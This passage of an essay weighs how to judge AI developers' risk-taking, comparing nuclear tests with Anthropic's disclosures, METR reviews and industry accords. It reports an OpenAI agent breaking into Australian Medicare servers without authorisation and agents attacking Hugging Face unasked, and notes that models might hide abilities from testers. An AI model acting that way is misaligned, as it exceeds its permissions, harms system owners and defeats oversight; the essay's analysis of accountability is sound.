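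Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the Trinity test. But Compton's limit was for the risk of one test ending the world, while Amodei's estimate covers the risk from every developer and includes disasters that most people would survive. To judge Anthropic, we would need to know how much its own decisions raise or lower the total risk.

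Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of the people who gave these warnings never fully believed them, and that talk of the end of the world helped to attract money and respect. If so, these people believed they were taking a smaller risk than they announced. Few of them would want to offer that as a defence, and it would not be a good one. In Harman's example, the woman who thinks the powder may be cyanide is to blame whether or not she vividly imagines the death.

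Developers can't plead moral ignorance any more easily. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. Amodei wrote in September that building AI too fast "is reckless". Fricker would excuse people who were in no position to have the relevant moral thought, but Amodei and these employees published it.

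### What Anthropic knew and what it published

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is reached only if the company observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is automating that research. The threshold is an early warning, since at that speed dangerous abilities could arrive before anybody has prepared for them.

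In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

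METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. It also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration of AI R&D, and that the company had plausibly already crossed its threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same day, drew on more than two months of access to internal data and staff. Most of the team judged that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI itself.

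Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Faulting the August report for missing what METR found in October would be hindsight bias. Judging it against the private version avoids this problem because Anthropic wrote that version at the time. The public wording matched the company's central estimate but left out a doubt that mattered a good deal because the threshold was exactly 2. If the risk really was low, the omission probably hurt nobody, but it is still a fault in what the company told people. On an ex ante view, it would have been the same fault if the models had gone on to cause a disaster.

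### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

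Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the model predicts that AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

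The figure of two or three days measures only how much later the dangerous models arrive, so it is less damning than it sounds. Anthropic's stated aim was to have better security and alignment by the time they arrive, and six weeks of work on that might lower the risk even if the models arrived on the original date. An ex ante judge would therefore have to find out what the staff achieved in those weeks. On Talbert's view, the delay carries some weight whatever they achieved, because giving up six weeks of a short lead is evidence that a company cares about other people's safety. That evidence is weaker if the company expected to lose very little by the delay.

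### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it used a public reporting page to run its own instructions on a government server without a password. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model reached four government systems, starting on 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach began, the company sent a five-paragraph message to a public inbox at the agency responsible.

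Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) separates what OpenAI and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, agree on from what they dispute. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both say there is no evidence that it reached any patient's records.

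The agent apparently reached no patient records, but that may have been luck. If the same method had worked on a server full of medical histories, people would have judged OpenAI much more harshly, even though the agent and the safeguards would have been the same. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what it had reason to expect of its agents in June and how closely it watched them. The company found the breach only because a different incident had made it look, which is not a good sign.

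The timing of the notification is easier to judge. OpenAI knew from mid-August that its model had been inside a foreign government's systems, but took about four weeks to tell that government. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and concedes that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Neither ignorance nor luck explains this decision, so people holding any of the three views should judge it in much the same way. The government was also slow, as officials read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

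### The critics' case

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares companies racing to build AI to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the driver, unlike the companies, asks his passengers first. Häggström accepts that AI companies cannot get individual consent from eight billion people, since giving everyone a veto would prohibit nearly every large project, but he thinks they need a democratic mandate and don't have one.

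He also compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the closing words of the physicists' report on igniting the atmosphere. OpenAI looks worse in one way, because it had already written down its doubts when it released the model, while the physicists wrote their report after the test. But OpenAI also published its doubts, so outsiders could object, whereas nobody outside the Manhattan Project could in July 1945.

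The more important difference is that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate a margin of safety, while AI developers have no equivalent calculation. They test their models, but Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers everything a model may encounter in use, and that a clever enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. That GPT-4 caused no catastrophe is only weak evidence that OpenAI had good grounds for expecting none.

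Häggström adds a warning about limits on risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If companies applied that limit to each new model separately, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with bridge engineers, who aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10% risk is 10,000 times that limit. They think AI researchers have got used to risks this high, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings. A developer could answer that bridge engineers can learn from thousands of earlier bridges, and that a new technology can't meet the standards of an old one. The lack of earlier examples explains why the risk is high, but it is a poor reason to accept it.

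### Testing the developers' case on 1945 and 1954

Musk gave the simplest defence in 2025, when he said of AI that "it's happening whether I do it or not". This would have been a poor excuse for the Trinity test in July 1945, because Germany was already out of the war and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. It would have worked better for the Castle Bravo test in 1954, when the United States had a nuclear rival. But that rivalry could at most justify building a hydrogen bomb, not firing it with Rongelap downwind when the commanders could have waited for better weather. Competition might likewise excuse a company for building AI at all, but not for omitting a precaution it could take without falling behind.

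The argument has more force for precautions that would make a company fall behind its rivals, but even then it proves less than it seems to. If two assassins shoot a man and either bullet alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but few people would excuse either of them. Rivals may also be more willing to stop than the argument's proponents assume. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, although Nvidia's chief executive had dissented and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. Agreeing in public is easy, however, and none of those who agreed had yet given anything up.

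Another defence is that AI's benefits are very large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Large benefits would have justified considerable risk in 1945 if the planners had reason to think the bomb would end the war sooner. This defence is weaker for Bravo, because the people of Rongelap bore the risk and gained almost nothing. AI has a better case than Bravo, since a cure for cancer could eventually help people everywhere.

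But a slower pace postpones these benefits without cancelling them. Suppose that advanced AI would save 30 million lives a year, and that the feared catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives, and it is worth that price if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than

30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk is anywhere near the figure he gave in 2023, the size of the benefits is a reason to slow down, as he now recommends. He answers those who want him to stop alone with the first defence, that other companies or authoritarian states would carry on.

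One defence of this risk-taking is that careful people should lead. Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how people build it, and so rejects the comparison to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He hopes that Anthropic's example will push its competitors towards safer practices and make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

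In 1945 the same argument would have supported letting physicists who took the ignition problem seriously build the bomb before people who might not. It would not have excused their failure to warn the ranchers. In 1954 the designers of Bravo were among the most experienced in the world, but they assumed that lithium-7 would add nothing to the yield. A reputation for care does not excuse a careless act, and may encourage others to check less. Häggström also notes that distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group of founders thought it would develop AI more safely than its rivals, and each added another competitor to the race.

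The unlucky test director could say that he had no control over the wind. If Amodei is right that the size of the risk from AI depends on its builders' choices, a developer who shares that belief can hardly blame the result on luck, at least for the part that depended on its own choices.

### Two futures

A hypothetical company releases a model in 2027, meeting every rule then in force but accepting a risk that its evidence does not justify. The same decision, made on the same information, could be followed by either of two futures. In one, the model causes no disaster, and by 2045 AI has cured most cancers. In the other, copies of the model shut down power grids and hospitals for several weeks in 2028, and 20,000 people die before engineers regain control.

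| How people judge the company | Great benefits and no disaster | A serious disaster that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| By the risk as it could be known | To blame for taking an unjustified risk; the cures are no defence | To blame to the same degree; the deaths add nothing |
| By the outcome as well | To blame for the risk alone | More to blame, because it took a bad risk and people died of it |
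| By the standards of the time | Excused, unless people in its position could have been expected to see that the rules were too weak | The same verdict as in the other future |

The verdicts differ most if things turn out well. Someone who judges by the risk that could have been known at the time has to criticise people whom nearly everyone else is thanking, perhaps including patients who would have died without them. Defenders of resultant luck can criticise them too, but in practice people tend to blame lucky risk-takers very little. If there is a disaster, probably everyone but the strictest defenders of the standards of the time will condemn the company, though they will disagree about how much blame it deserves.

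In the second future, companies would also be judged differently from each other. A competitor might have released an equally dangerous model that happened to do no harm. If outcomes count, that competitor is less to blame, even though the two companies differ only in luck. Amodei didn't make this distinction when he wrote about the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that every leading company should act "as if OAI-HF had happened to them". That is good ex ante reasoning, and it would be worth remembering after a disaster, when the companies that escaped will want to say it couldn't have happened to them.

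If the risk had been justified, the views would mostly agree. Nobody would be to blame in either future, but the company would plausibly still owe the victims of the disaster an explanation and help.

### Standards that developers help to write

The third row of the table raises a problem that hardly arises for an ordinary doctor or engineer, because AI companies play a large part in setting the standards of their own time. On 29 September 2026, six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later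 federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

That summary may prove too harsh. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

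A company that meets these commitments will be able to say that it followed the standards of its time. The Atomic Energy Commission could have said much the same about limits it set for its own plants. The Advisory Committee's reasoning about agency policies implies that a company needs an excuse for breaking its own rule. But following its own rule is weak evidence that a company took reasonable care, especially if doing so required no sacrifice. Crossing its own threshold without saying so can therefore count heavily against Anthropic, but staying below the threshold would not show that the risk was acceptable.

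Later judges will also be able to compare AI developers' conduct with other standards from 2026, including the employees' statement and the bridge engineers' limit. Learned Hand's remark that a whole trade may have lagged also applies, and that criticism will be hard to dismiss as hindsight because people inside the trade were making it at the time.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that these removals made the work harder to check. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but thought that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be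 ideal".

The company's reason has some merit, since publishing instructions for faster progress would be odd if faster progress is dangerous. But the same details are commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company chose what to cut for safety or commercial reasons. The officials who hid the plutonium injections could also have cited security, but they seem to have feared lawsuits.

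Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. When a company allows the publication of a critical review it could have vetoed, that is good evidence that it tolerated criticism on that occasion, but not evidence about any reviews that it blocked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, proposes that Congress subpoena the full evidence, which would at least let somebody outside the company decide what has to stay secret.

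If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to judge its developers. Survival, on the other hand, would be only weak evidence that the risk was small. People therefore have to judge now, before the outcome is known, whether developers are right to take that risk. Häggström makes such a judgment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, waiting 14 days after each would delay that loss by 84 days. Whether his principle applies to Amodei depends on whether Anthropic's work makes the catastrophe more or less likely, which the two disagree about.

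### What a developer could record now

People judging the nuclear cases today mainly lack records, made at the time, of how the risks were assessed. Compton's limit is known only secondhand, and the evidence of Bethe's confidence comes largely from late interviews. Nobody seems to have written down why the designers of Bravo thought they could ignore lithium-7. AI developers could spare their own judges these problems with little effort by recording their reasoning when they decide to take a risk.

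A later judgment could start with dated estimates of the risk. A useful estimate names the event and the period, and gives its probability both if the company goes ahead and if it does not. A company that puts the chance of human extinction at 10% if it proceeds and 11% if it stops is claiming to make the world safer. One that puts it at 10% and 9% is accepting an expected loss of 80 million lives. Both could report the same headline figure of 10%. A very wide range doesn't help much either. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", an honest answer but one compatible with almost any decision.

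No one can ever check an estimate of extinction risk against results, so developers should also forecast smaller events, such as how many times their agents will enter a system without permission in the next year. If a company expects one such breach and has nine, its estimates of the larger risks deserve less trust. Some estimates should come from people who gain nothing if the project goes ahead.

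Developers' reasons for taking a risk matter as much as their numerical estimates of it. Amodei has written that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. People can still dispute this, but they know what he thought. He has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be much easier to judge if the company wrote down, before running its tests, which results would convince it of this.

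Dissent is easily lost from the record, especially when managers overrule it, as they did before the *Challenger* launch. A developer could let employees who object to a release record their objections in their own words, next to the answers they received. If nobody objected, the record should state who had the chance to, because silence from people who never saw the plan doesn't show that they agreed with it.

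The most revealing entries might be the precautions that a company considered and rejected. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on better monitoring, which would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. The expected saving is

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

Under Hand's formula, failing to buy the monitoring would be negligent whether or not the disaster happened. An inquiry could reach that verdict only if someone had recorded at the time the price, the probabilities and the decision.

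Companies have reasons not to keep such a record. As Ramakrishnan points out, an opponent can use a written estimate of danger in court, and secrets in it might help competitors. One solution would be for an outside body to hold dated copies under seal and release them after a fixed number of years, or earlier if there is a disaster. The copies should be outside the company because companies merge, fail and delete things, and the people with the most to explain should not be the only ones who decide what to keep. Methods that would help a competitor in 2026 will probably be useless to one in 2036, so the case for secrecy should weaken with time. Until the copies are released, the public could at least see a list of what the sealed file contains, as METR did by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
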